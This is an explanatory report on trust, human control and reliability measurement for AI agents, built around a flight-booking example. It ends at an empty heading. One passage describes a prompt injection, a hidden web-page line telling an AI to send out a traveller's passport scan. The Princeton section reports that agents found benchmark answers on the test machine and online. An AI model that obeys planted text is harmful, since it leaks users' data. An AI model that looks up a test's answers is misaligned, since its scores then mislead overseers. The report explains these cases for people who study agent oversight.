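# Trust and control in deploying AI agents in unconstrained real-world settings

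## What is an AI agent, and what is an unconstrained setting?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions to reach a goal and carries them out with tools. A tool is any function the agent can call to read or change something, such as a web browser, a database, a calendar or a payment service. A chatbot answers a person's question with text, whereas an agent is given a piece of work and opens files, fills in forms, sends messages or spends money to get it done. Its mistakes therefore have effects outside the conversation, so whoever deploys it has to decide how far to trust it and how much control to keep.

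Engineers were building software they called "agents" in the 1990s, long before language models. The current kind spread after OpenAI gave developers a standard way for its models to call functions in 2023, and again after Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools, in late 2024. There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, and agents overlap with chatbots. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied usage records from two OpenAI products, the chatbot ChatGPT and the agent Codex. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex called at least one external tool, but so did 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT. The clearer difference is that users mostly ask Codex to produce or change something, often over many steps, and not only to inform or advise them.

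### One booking, step by step

Suppose a traveller types: "Move my Friday flight to Lisbon to Saturday morning, as long as the change costs less than £80."

The language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs a scaffold to reach the airline's systems. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and runs its loop. It assembles one long text containing standing instructions from the company that built the agent, the traveller's request, anything worth keeping from earlier sessions (such as a preference for aisle seats), and a description of each tool with the inputs it needs. The model reads this text and writes out a call to one tool, such as a booking lookup with the traveller's surname and reference number. The scaffold runs the call and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and chooses again.

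The lookup returns two flights, an outbound one on Friday and a return a week later. The model picks the outbound flight and searches for flights on Saturday before noon. The search finds a 07:10 departure with a £45 change fee and an 11:30 departure with a £95 fee. The £95 fee is over the traveller's limit, so the model looks up the fare rules for the earlier flight, finds that they permit the change, and calls the tool that makes it. The airline's system returns a confirmation code. The model then writes a message to the traveller instead of calling another tool, which the scaffold treats as the signal to stop. The first three tool calls only read information, while the fourth changed the booking and incurred the £45 fee.

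*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, describes the loop in general terms. An agent has a model π, a memory M, a set of tools T and a set of verifiers V, and it works in an environment E. In round t, the agent takes an observation oₜ from the environment and retrieves the relevant memory mₜ. The model uses both to propose an action. The verifiers check the proposal, and the agent executes what passes. Execution changes the environment from Eₜ to Eₜ₊₁ and updates the memory, and the next round starts from this new state. A verifier can be any check made before a proposed action takes effect, such as checking that the date exists, that the fee is below £80 or that a person has agreed. In this scheme, the model draws its proposal from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different choices on different runs.

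Because the scaffold executes the agent's actions, its designer can set limits in several places. Xu describes caps on time, on the number of tool calls and on permissible side effects, lists of permitted actions, and strict formats for tool inputs that ordinary software can check before anything runs. Some designs also split the work between a planner, which proposes the steps, and an executor, which carries them out under tighter permissions. A booking agent with no cancellation tool cannot cancel a ticket, even if the model misreads the request. That limit no longer holds if the agent also has a web browser and the traveller's airline password, because it could then cancel the ticket on the airline's website.

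### What changes when a model acts

Suppose the model misreads the fare rules and mistakes a fixed ticket for a flexible one. A chatbot would give the traveller a wrong answer, which they could check against the airline's page or ignore. An agent might cancel the Friday ticket as a step towards rebooking and only then find that the last Saturday seat has gone, leaving the traveller with no flight and perhaps no refund. A chatbot's wrong answer can also do harm when somebody acts on it, but that person has a chance to catch the error first. An agent's user has that chance only if somebody has built in a check before the agent acts.

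How much this matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action. An irreversible action is one that nobody can undo, or that can be undone only with great difficulty or expense. Xu places actions on a range from read-only queries, which carry little risk, to writes, software deployments and payments. The agents Xu describes run queries with little deliberation but require extra verification or human confirmation before the riskier actions. A tool's name is a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone. The same cancellation call is harmless for a fully refundable fare but final for a non-refundable one, and a deletion can be minor or disastrous depending on whether a backup exists.

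Small errors also compound over long tasks, Xu notes, because each step builds on the results of earlier ones. If the model picks the return flight instead of the outbound one after the first lookup, the agent will move the wrong flight even if every later step is correct. Users have been giving agents longer tasks, in which this can happen. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. The task lengths are estimates, so the exact multiple is uncertain. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week, and a person doing that cannot watch every step each agent takes.

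### Settings that nobody can list in advance

To test the booking agent, a developer will usually build a small simulated environment. It might contain a mock airline with 200 invented customers, a simulated traveller with a fixed request, and a few tools. After each run, a program compares the database with the correct result, and the developer resets the environment. Nothing in it changes unless the developer changes it, no real person loses a seat, and a failed run wastes only computing time.

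An unconstrained setting is a deployment where nobody can list all the tasks, inputs and possible actions in advance. It differs from a test environment in several ways. Requests are open-ended, so "my mother is ill, sort out the trip" might call for a new flight, a hotel cancellation, an insurance claim or a phone call. Inputs may be false or hostile, since the agent reads emails and web pages that strangers wrote. The systems the agent uses can change or fail. An airline may redesign its website overnight, or its payment service may time out after taking the money but before confirming the change. Other people have a stake in the outcome, such as a companion on the same booking who did not ask for the change. And with a browser, an email account and a bank card, the agent can do almost anything a person could do with them, including things its developer never thought of.

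How unconstrained a setting is depends on how much remains open after the developer has set the agent's rules and limits. An airline's customer-service agent with one tool to look up bookings and another to change them can take only a few actions, though customers can still write anything to it. A personal agent with access to a whole computer is far less constrained. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026 ordinary users began letting agents such as Codex, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code manage calendars, read and write files, control web browsers and run scripts. A script can do whatever the user's account permits, so no one can list every action such an agent might take.

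### Accuracy, trust, control and related terms

Accuracy is the average share of tasks an agent completes correctly. If the booking agent makes 92 out of 100 changes as the travellers asked, its accuracy is 92%. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the agent behaves, and an agent with high average accuracy can still be unreliable. A reliable booking agent gives the same result when a traveller repeats the request, copes with odd phrasing or a slow website, fails on the kinds of booking where its users expect it to fail, and does little damage when it fails. Researchers often measure these qualities on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. One measure of consistency, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task.

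Trusting an agent means relying on it without checking everything it does. Trust is calibrated when it matches how dependable the agent is. If a travel-booking agent searches well but sometimes misreads fares, a traveller with calibrated trust lets it search alone and checks the fare before it pays. Checking every search would waste time, and never checking fares would eventually cost the traveller money.

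Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must approve or step in. One version of the booking agent may only suggest a flight, while another version using the same model may rebook and report afterwards. Control is the ability to limit, observe, stop, correct and undo what the agent does. A spending cap on the card, a log of every tool call and a way to restore the old ticket all increase control. Human oversight means people monitoring, approving, correcting or overriding the agent. A spending cap provides control even when nobody is watching, whereas a supervisor who reads the log a day late is overseeing the agent but can no longer stop it. An oversight policy is a rule that says which of an agent's actions or results a person must review, for example every change that costs more than £50. A permission prompt is a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes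 it.

Prompt injection is text that somebody places in material an agent will read, so that the agent follows their instructions instead of its user's. While moving the flight, the agent might open a hotel's page to check the new arrival date. The page could contain a line in white letters on a white background, invisible to the traveller, that tells any AI system to forward the guest's passport scan to a certain address. The scaffold adds the page to the same text that holds the traveller's request, and the model may treat the planted line as one more thing to do.

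### How widely people used agents in 2026

In the second half of 2026, agents were an everyday tool for programmers, but still only a minority of the general public used them. Ipsos (2026) polled 2,021 American adults in March for the research institute Epoch AI and found that 49% had used no AI service in the past week. Of those who had used one, 9% had at some point used a system that completed tasks autonomously, which is 4% to 5% of all adults. That estimate leaves out anyone who had tried an agent before but used no AI that week. In late September, Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reported a survey of 7,675 people that put use of agentic AI at 8% of US adults, with 18% calling agents a good idea. The two surveys differ too much to show a trend in agent use, but AI use in general did grow between them. The share of US adults who used any AI at least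 six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, according to Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

Usage records for OpenAI's Codex show a similar gap between personal and work use. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, but Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used it in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users on business accounts.

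The most direct figures for organisations come from the consultancy McKinsey. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. These figures are probably too high for a typical firm, because nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents reported regular use of AI of some kind in at least one business function, while official surveys find far less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, put AI use in a business function at 18% of American firms between November 2025 and January 2026. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026.

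Those two official figures cover AI in general, so they don't measure the use of agents. ONS's list of technologies includes language models, image processing and robotics, but not agents. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) is slightly more specific. It reports that 19.2% of Canadian businesses had used AI in the past year, and that 28.2% of those used "virtual agents or chat bots". That is about 5% of all businesses, but the category mixes agents with simple chat windows. A survey of 3,500 British businesses by Technopolis Group and IFF Research counted agents separately and found that they were the least used type of AI among adopters, but its fieldwork dates from early 2025.

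Programmers use agents far more than the general public does. JetBrains (2026), a company that makes programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey by the question-and-answer site for programmers, 37% of all respondents used agents at work daily in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. Among developers, the 2026 share was 40%. The surveys reached different people in different months, and JetBrains counted any coding agent, whether it ran on the developer's own machine or in the cloud. Even 40% is five times the share of American adults who used agents at all, according to the September report.

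## Why does reliability affect trust and human control?

The theory of trust in automation grew out of studies of pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, who had to decide how far to rely on automatic systems decades before language-model agents existed. Its central idea is that people should rely on a system as much as its performance warrants, and that relying on it too much or too little leads to accidents or waste. An agent's reliability therefore affects both how much trust it deserves and how much people still need to check it.

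### Too much trust and too little

In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley described four ways people deal with automation. Use means voluntarily switching an automatic system on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, so that operators monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse happens when designers automate functions, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it. Those people are left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do. For example, a firm might give an agent all its refunds and have one employee click "approve" 600 times a day. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can lead to misuse and disuse.

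Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. By their definition, a person trusts a system when they expect it to help them reach their goals, even though the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if it fails. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but still run the process by hand because switching the controller on takes too long. People depend on trust most when a system is too complex to understand fully and they cannot watch it directly. Both conditions apply when an agent works through dozens of websites while its user does something else.

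Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two qualities of trust, resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution when differences in capability lead to similar differences in trust. A traveller whose trust has poor resolution would trust an agent that reads 99% of fares correctly barely more than one that reads 70% correctly. Trust is specific when it differs between an agent's functions, such as searching and reading fares, or changes with the situation. For example, the traveller might be more careful for a while after the airline changes its website.

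People base their trust on a system's performance, on how it works, and on what its designers built it to do. Research on personal relationships suggests that trust based only on past performance is more fragile than trust that also rests on an understanding of motives. Users of an AI agent often have to rely mostly on its past performance, because they can see whether, for example, earlier bookings were right but have limited insight into how the model chose its actions. A few unexplained failures can therefore greatly reduce their trust.

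Lee and See give examples of too much trust. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Too little trust rarely has such visible effects. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit of installing them.

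According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse because designers often forget how rare the real problem is. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments and gets 1% of them wrong. It pauses to warn its user on 95% of the wrong payments and 5% of the correct ones. The user sees 95 true warnings and 495 false ones, so about five in six warnings are false. A user who notices this may start to dismiss the warnings unread or stop using the agent.

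A general readiness to trust machines is different from overtrust. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system they are using, but say this needs more research.

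### Why more autonomy requires more reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it needs to be. A programmer who uses a coding assistant reads its suggestions before accepting them, so an inconsistent suggestion is merely annoying. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability. When an agent manages a database unattended, nobody checks its actions before they take effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unattended.

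Suppose a travel agency's agent handles 200 flight changes a week and gets 90% of them right. If a clerk checks every change before it goes through, the agency still avoids most of the searching and form-filling, and the clerk can correct most of the 20 mistakes. If nobody checks, 20 travellers a week end up with the wrong flight. The pattern of failures matters as much as their number. If all 20 mistakes involve trips with several stops, the agency can send those trips to the clerk and leave the rest to the agent, but if the mistakes are random, the clerk has to check all 200 changes to find them.

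Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention even as models become more capable. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but current models are far from this on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Their argument is stronger in unconstrained settings than for a narrow job that never changes, where an agent might come close to perfection. When agents improve in unconstrained settings, people give them longer and harder tasks, as Codex users did in the first half of 2026.

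A more serious problem is that a human reviewer may not make up for an agent's errors. Parasuraman and Riley list the reliability and consistency of automation among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. A clerk who has approved 500 correct changes by an agent in a row may stop reading them. The agent would then be working almost unsupervised, although the records would show that a person had approved each change.

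### How errors compound over many steps

A long task requires more reliability at each step than a short one. If every step succeeds with probability q, failures are independent, and nobody repairs them, the chance of completing n steps without an error is qⁿ. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time at each step therefore has about a 61% chance of completing 50 steps. That chance falls to about 8% if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and rises to about 95% if each succeeds 99.9% of the time. To complete all 50 steps 99% of the time, the agent could fail on only about one step in 5,000.

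Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to the time a task would take a person, proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this model, an agent could succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% of the time on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% of the time on tasks a seventieth as long.

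Real agents depart from this formula for several reasons, one of which is that some tasks are much easier than others. Suppose an agent never fails on half its tasks and succeeds on 98% of steps in the other half. It averages 99% per step, but completes 68% of 50-step tasks and 51% of 200-step tasks, whereas the formula would give 61% and 13%. Repeated runs show this kind of clustering. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs at one task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

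Agents also notice and repair some of their mistakes. If the agent in the first example repaired half its errors, its chance of completing 50 steps would rise from 61% to about 78%. METR's researchers examined records of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, whereas older ones tended to repeat the action that had failed. An agent can redo a wrong search or fix a badly written file, but it can't undo a nonrefundable payment.

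Other evidence points the opposite way, because a step can become harder in a longer task. Zhao ran four experiments on two openly available reasoning models, using an artificial task in which a program could check every step. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, the models did worse on the same opening steps in all four experiments. The largest part of the drop came from having to keep track of longer lists. The size of the drop may differ for bookings or programming, but the result means that developers cannot safely estimate performance on a long task by testing its parts separately.

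Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate, concluding in 2026 that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that researchers cannot establish this from the usual data. They generally run agents on tasks of different lengths and plot the success rate against length. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk of failure, can produce the same curve as a risk that falls within each task, because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early and the runs that last are mostly on easy ones. A user who sees an agent complete a hundred steps without trouble may therefore be watching an easy task, and the risk on the next step may be no lower than at the start.

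METR's results also suggest that Ord's ratios are too optimistic. For the models it tested, tasks had to be four to six times shorter to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%, compared with about three times shorter if the risk of failure were constant. METR had too little data to confidently measure success rates as high as 95%, but rates that high matter most when nobody checks the work.

### When is it worth having a person check?

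Reviewing an agent's action takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, d the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, only missed errors cause a loss, so the expected cost is p × L × (1 − d) + c. Review is therefore worthwhile when p × L × d, the expected loss it prevents, exceeds c.

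Suppose an agent gets 2% of flight changes wrong, each mistake costs £400, a reviewer catches 70% of mistakes, and each review takes £1.50 of the reviewer's time. A review then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × £400 × 0.7 = £5.60, which is more than it costs. If a wrong flight search wastes only £2 of someone's time, reviewing it would save less than 3p at the same rates. Reviewing all 50 steps of a long booking would cost £75, while reviewing only the final payment would cost £1.50. But the payment review works only if the reviewer can see which flight the agent has chosen as well as the price.

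Under the rule, a more reliable agent needs less control. With the same loss and the same reviewer, checking flight changes costs more than it saves once the agent gets fewer than about 0.5% of them wrong. But when the possible loss is very large, checking can still be worthwhile even if errors are rare. If an action has a one in 10,000 chance of deleting a customer database worth £500,000, the expected loss is £50 each time, so a reviewer who catches only half of such errors still saves £25 per action on average.

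A review can also cost more than it saves if the reviewer is careless. If the person checking flight changes no longer reads them carefully and catches only 10% of mistakes, each review costs £1.50 and saves 80p on average. The agency would save money by dropping the reviews, but mistakes would then cost it an average of £8 each time the agent changes a flight. Improving the reviews, perhaps by showing the old and new flights side by side, could save more than dropping them or leaving them as they are.

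The formula is a simplification. It uses averages, so a small firm might sensibly pay for a review that isn't worth the cost on average if one bad loss would bankrupt it. A company that counts only its own losses will also check too little, since some of the damage falls on customers and other people. Reviewers sometimes block correct actions, a cost the formula leaves out. The value of p is hardest to estimate for rare, severe errors, where it matters most.

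### How reliance grows with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides evidence on how people extend their reliance on agents. The company analysed records from Claude Code, its own programming agent, and from the interface through which other companies build products on its models. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for the other products it had a sample of 998,481 tool calls that it could not join into sessions. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the records themselves, so they had Anthropic's model Claude rate features such as risk and human involvement.

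By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work to when it stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

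Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the change of settings could itself explain part of the rise in interruptions, since users who are asked about every action can refuse at the prompt and have less need to interrupt. Also, not every interruption catches an error. Users were correcting the agent or supplying missing technical context in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

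The study measures reliance, in Lee and See's sense, rather than trust. Some users may simply have learned how to turn the prompts off. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to rely on the agent from the start, and they may give it different work. Anthropic did not measure how many errors users missed, so its figures cannot show whether users' growing reliance was justified. Nearly all the sessions involved programming, where people can run the result to see whether it works, while a wrong clause in a contract is much harder to spot.

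Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They did not jump when new models came out, but grew steadily, so Anthropic argues that better models alone cannot explain the change. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, though it warns that task difficulty and running time are not directly comparable.

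The five-hour figure is for a 50% success rate, which is a poor standard for work that nobody checks. By Ord's ratios, the same model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about four minutes, and METR's data suggest that even this could be optimistic. Whether there is an overhang therefore depends on how reliable the work has to be. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Claude Code and access to its models. In the same study, it advises governments not to require human approval of every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

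The figures from other companies' products are more reassuring about present risks. Only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Human involvement also fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

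### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. The driving automation levels for cars are a later example. For AI agents, the framework adopts five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

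Each of these levels corresponds to a role for the user. A flight-booking agent could work at any of them with the same model and tools.

| Level | User's role | How the booking agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The traveller plans and books the trip, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The traveller and the agent share the work, and the traveller can take over at any time |
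| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the traveller about preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as paying |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the traveller can only read its log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues use the scale to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or safely let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. They propose that an independent body test agents and certify the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Renewal would be easier for an airline's booking agent than for a personal agent that visits new websites every day.

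However, their proposed test makes the level depend on capability again. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, and adds human involvement only if the agent falls short of a chosen success rate. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5, the highest level. If the chosen rate were 90%, the test would give level 5 to the same agent that Rabanser and colleagues consider potentially unacceptable without supervision. The test would also need to measure how the agent fails and how badly.

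### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the more control people give AI agents, the greater the risks to people. They compared the benefits and risks of agents across values such as safety, privacy and efficiency, and found that more autonomy can make agents more helpful but also increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. They saw no clear benefit in full autonomy, and favour agents that leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems.

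Part of the disagreement is about what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. Feng and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous when its user has no way to take part except an emergency off-switch. A coding agent that writes its own scripts but asks permission to run each one could rank near the top of the first scale but only at level 4 on the second. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, includes a stricter one in which the system performs all tasks without oversight or control, and reports that no such agent is yet in operation. Claude Code with automatic approval is not fully autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition, because its user can still interrupt it.

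Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions for agents in closed environments, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world, and for work so complex that human intervention would make the result worse. The first exception hardly conflicts with the view of Mitchell and colleagues, who object to agents that can escape their constraints. The second does conflict with it, but only supports leaving people out of individual decisions. An agent could make those decisions alone and still have a spending limit, restricted access and a user who can stop it.

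Even a very good reliability record may not justify giving up human control. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as a requirement for autonomy, which leaves open the possibility that an agent could meet it. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that developers can foresee what an agent will do once it can write and run code without restriction. Rabanser and colleagues give this doubt some support. They acknowledge that nobody can yet specify the full set of demands and operating conditions for agents that may encounter any website, tool or instruction, though engineers normally calculate reliability for a known set. They also stress that good reliability scores do not replace human oversight and monitoring.

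For actions that could cause enormous or irreversible harm, this favours Mitchell and colleagues' position. Human review of such actions is worthwhile even when errors are very rare, and no existing test can show that errors are rare enough to skip it. The case for review is weaker for everyday work with small, recoverable losses, where requiring a person's approval each time could be a greater burden than the mistakes. A developer can also make more work safe to delegate by limiting the possible loss. A booking agent with a £100 spending cap and access only to refundable fares can do little financial damage, even if nobody knows exactly how often it makes mistakes.

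## How reliable are agents, and how is it measured?

Two hypothetical booking agents each get 80% of flight changes right. The first always succeeds on the same 80 of 100 test changes and always fails on the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every change. A tester who runs each change once will score both at about 80%, although the second needs much more supervision because it could get any change wrong.

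Running each task several times reveals the difference. Pass^8 is the chance of succeeding on all of eight attempts. Averaged over all the tasks, it is 80% for the first agent, because that agent never fails on the changes it can make, and 0.8⁸, or about 17%, for the second. Another common measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. By this measure the second agent does better, with a pass@8 of almost 100% compared with the first agent's 80%. Pass@k is suitable when somebody can pick the best of several attempts, as a programmer can with eight versions of a function, but not when every attempt moves a real passenger.

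Testers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeded in c of its n runs at a task, they divide the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For example, five runs make ten possible pairs. If four of the runs succeeded, six of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^2 on that task is 60%.

τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, measures how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), agents that succeeded in 60% of single attempts on τ-bench could be only 25% consistent over several. Repeating identical tasks tests only one part of reliability. *ReliabilityBench* points out that real users phrase the same request in different ways, the services an agent calls sometimes fail, and data formats change without warning.

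### Four dimensions of reliability

The most detailed measurements come from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers set separate requirements for how repeatably a system behaves and how much damage its failures can do. The Princeton group divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and defines twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better.

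Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task under identical conditions. To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and records the share of runs that succeeded, p̂. The task's score is (2p̂ − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The first booking agent scores 1, and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. With only a few runs per task, chance pushes the score up. For example, with five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

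Two other consistency metrics compare the actions the agent took to reach its result in different runs, one by how often it used each type of action and the other by their order. A fourth metric, resource consistency, measures how much the agent's use of resources such as money, time and tool calls varies. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation between runs by the mean. If the average of these ratios is v, the score is e⁻ᵛ, so an agent that always uses the same amount of each resource scores 1.

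Robustness is how well an agent's accuracy holds up when conditions change. The formula is the same for each kind of change:

robustness = min(accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before it, 1)

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, so an agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. They apply this formula to tool failures, such as a flight search that times out; to changes in the environment, such as a new date format; and to changes in the wording of the request.

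Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. Calibration measures whether the confidence is right on average. The tester sorts tasks into groups by stated confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of successes:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total number of tasks. If an agent's stated confidence is 90% on a group of tasks but it succeeds on 55% of them, the gap for that group is 0.35.

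Discrimination measures whether confidence separates successes from failures. The tester pairs every success with every failure and calculates the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing at random would give 0.5. A booking agent that reports 80% confidence after every change, and gets 80% of changes right, is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use its confidence to decide which changes to check. A third metric, based on the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

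Safety has a narrow meaning in this study. It covers how often an agent breaks operating rules during legitimate work, and how serious the violations are. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. For each of the other tasks, the worst violation counts as 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high, and the harm score is 1 minus the average of these weights. The two combine as follows:

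safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The last term is the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, which is a standard way for engineers to calculate risk.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's overall reliability as the average of its consistency, robustness and predictability scores. They leave safety out because severe violations are rare, and averaging would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would have a safety score of 0.99, which would raise its average. They recommend making safety a separate requirement. The safety score can also hide severe violations. An agent with a minor violation in 4% of tasks and an agent with a severe one in 1% of tasks both score 0.99, so anyone comparing agents also needs to see how often violations occur and how severe they are.

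### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 questions that agents answer by browsing the web, reading files and running code. People typically answer over 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent deals with a simulated customer, follows the airline's rules and changes records in a database. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

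Each agent in the study attempted every task five times. The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words wherever its settings allowed. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite each request in five ways that imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. To test robustness to faults, they injected timeouts, server errors and other failures with a probability of 20%. They also changed the names and data formats in the agents' tools. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without checking the customer's identity.

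The researchers have corrected the study since releasing a first version, which covered 14 models, in February 2026. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results, explains that the original formula for outcome consistency gave a score of 0 to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored 0, but now scores 0.36. The researchers also found that agents could find the answers to GAIA questions, for example in a file on the test machine or in online copies of the benchmark, and blocked access to them. Consistency figures from the first version are therefore out of date, including any behind the summary in *New Paper*, an article about the study in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. The final version still supports that article's conclusion that nearly two years of progress had brought only modest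 gains in reliability.

### What the agents scored

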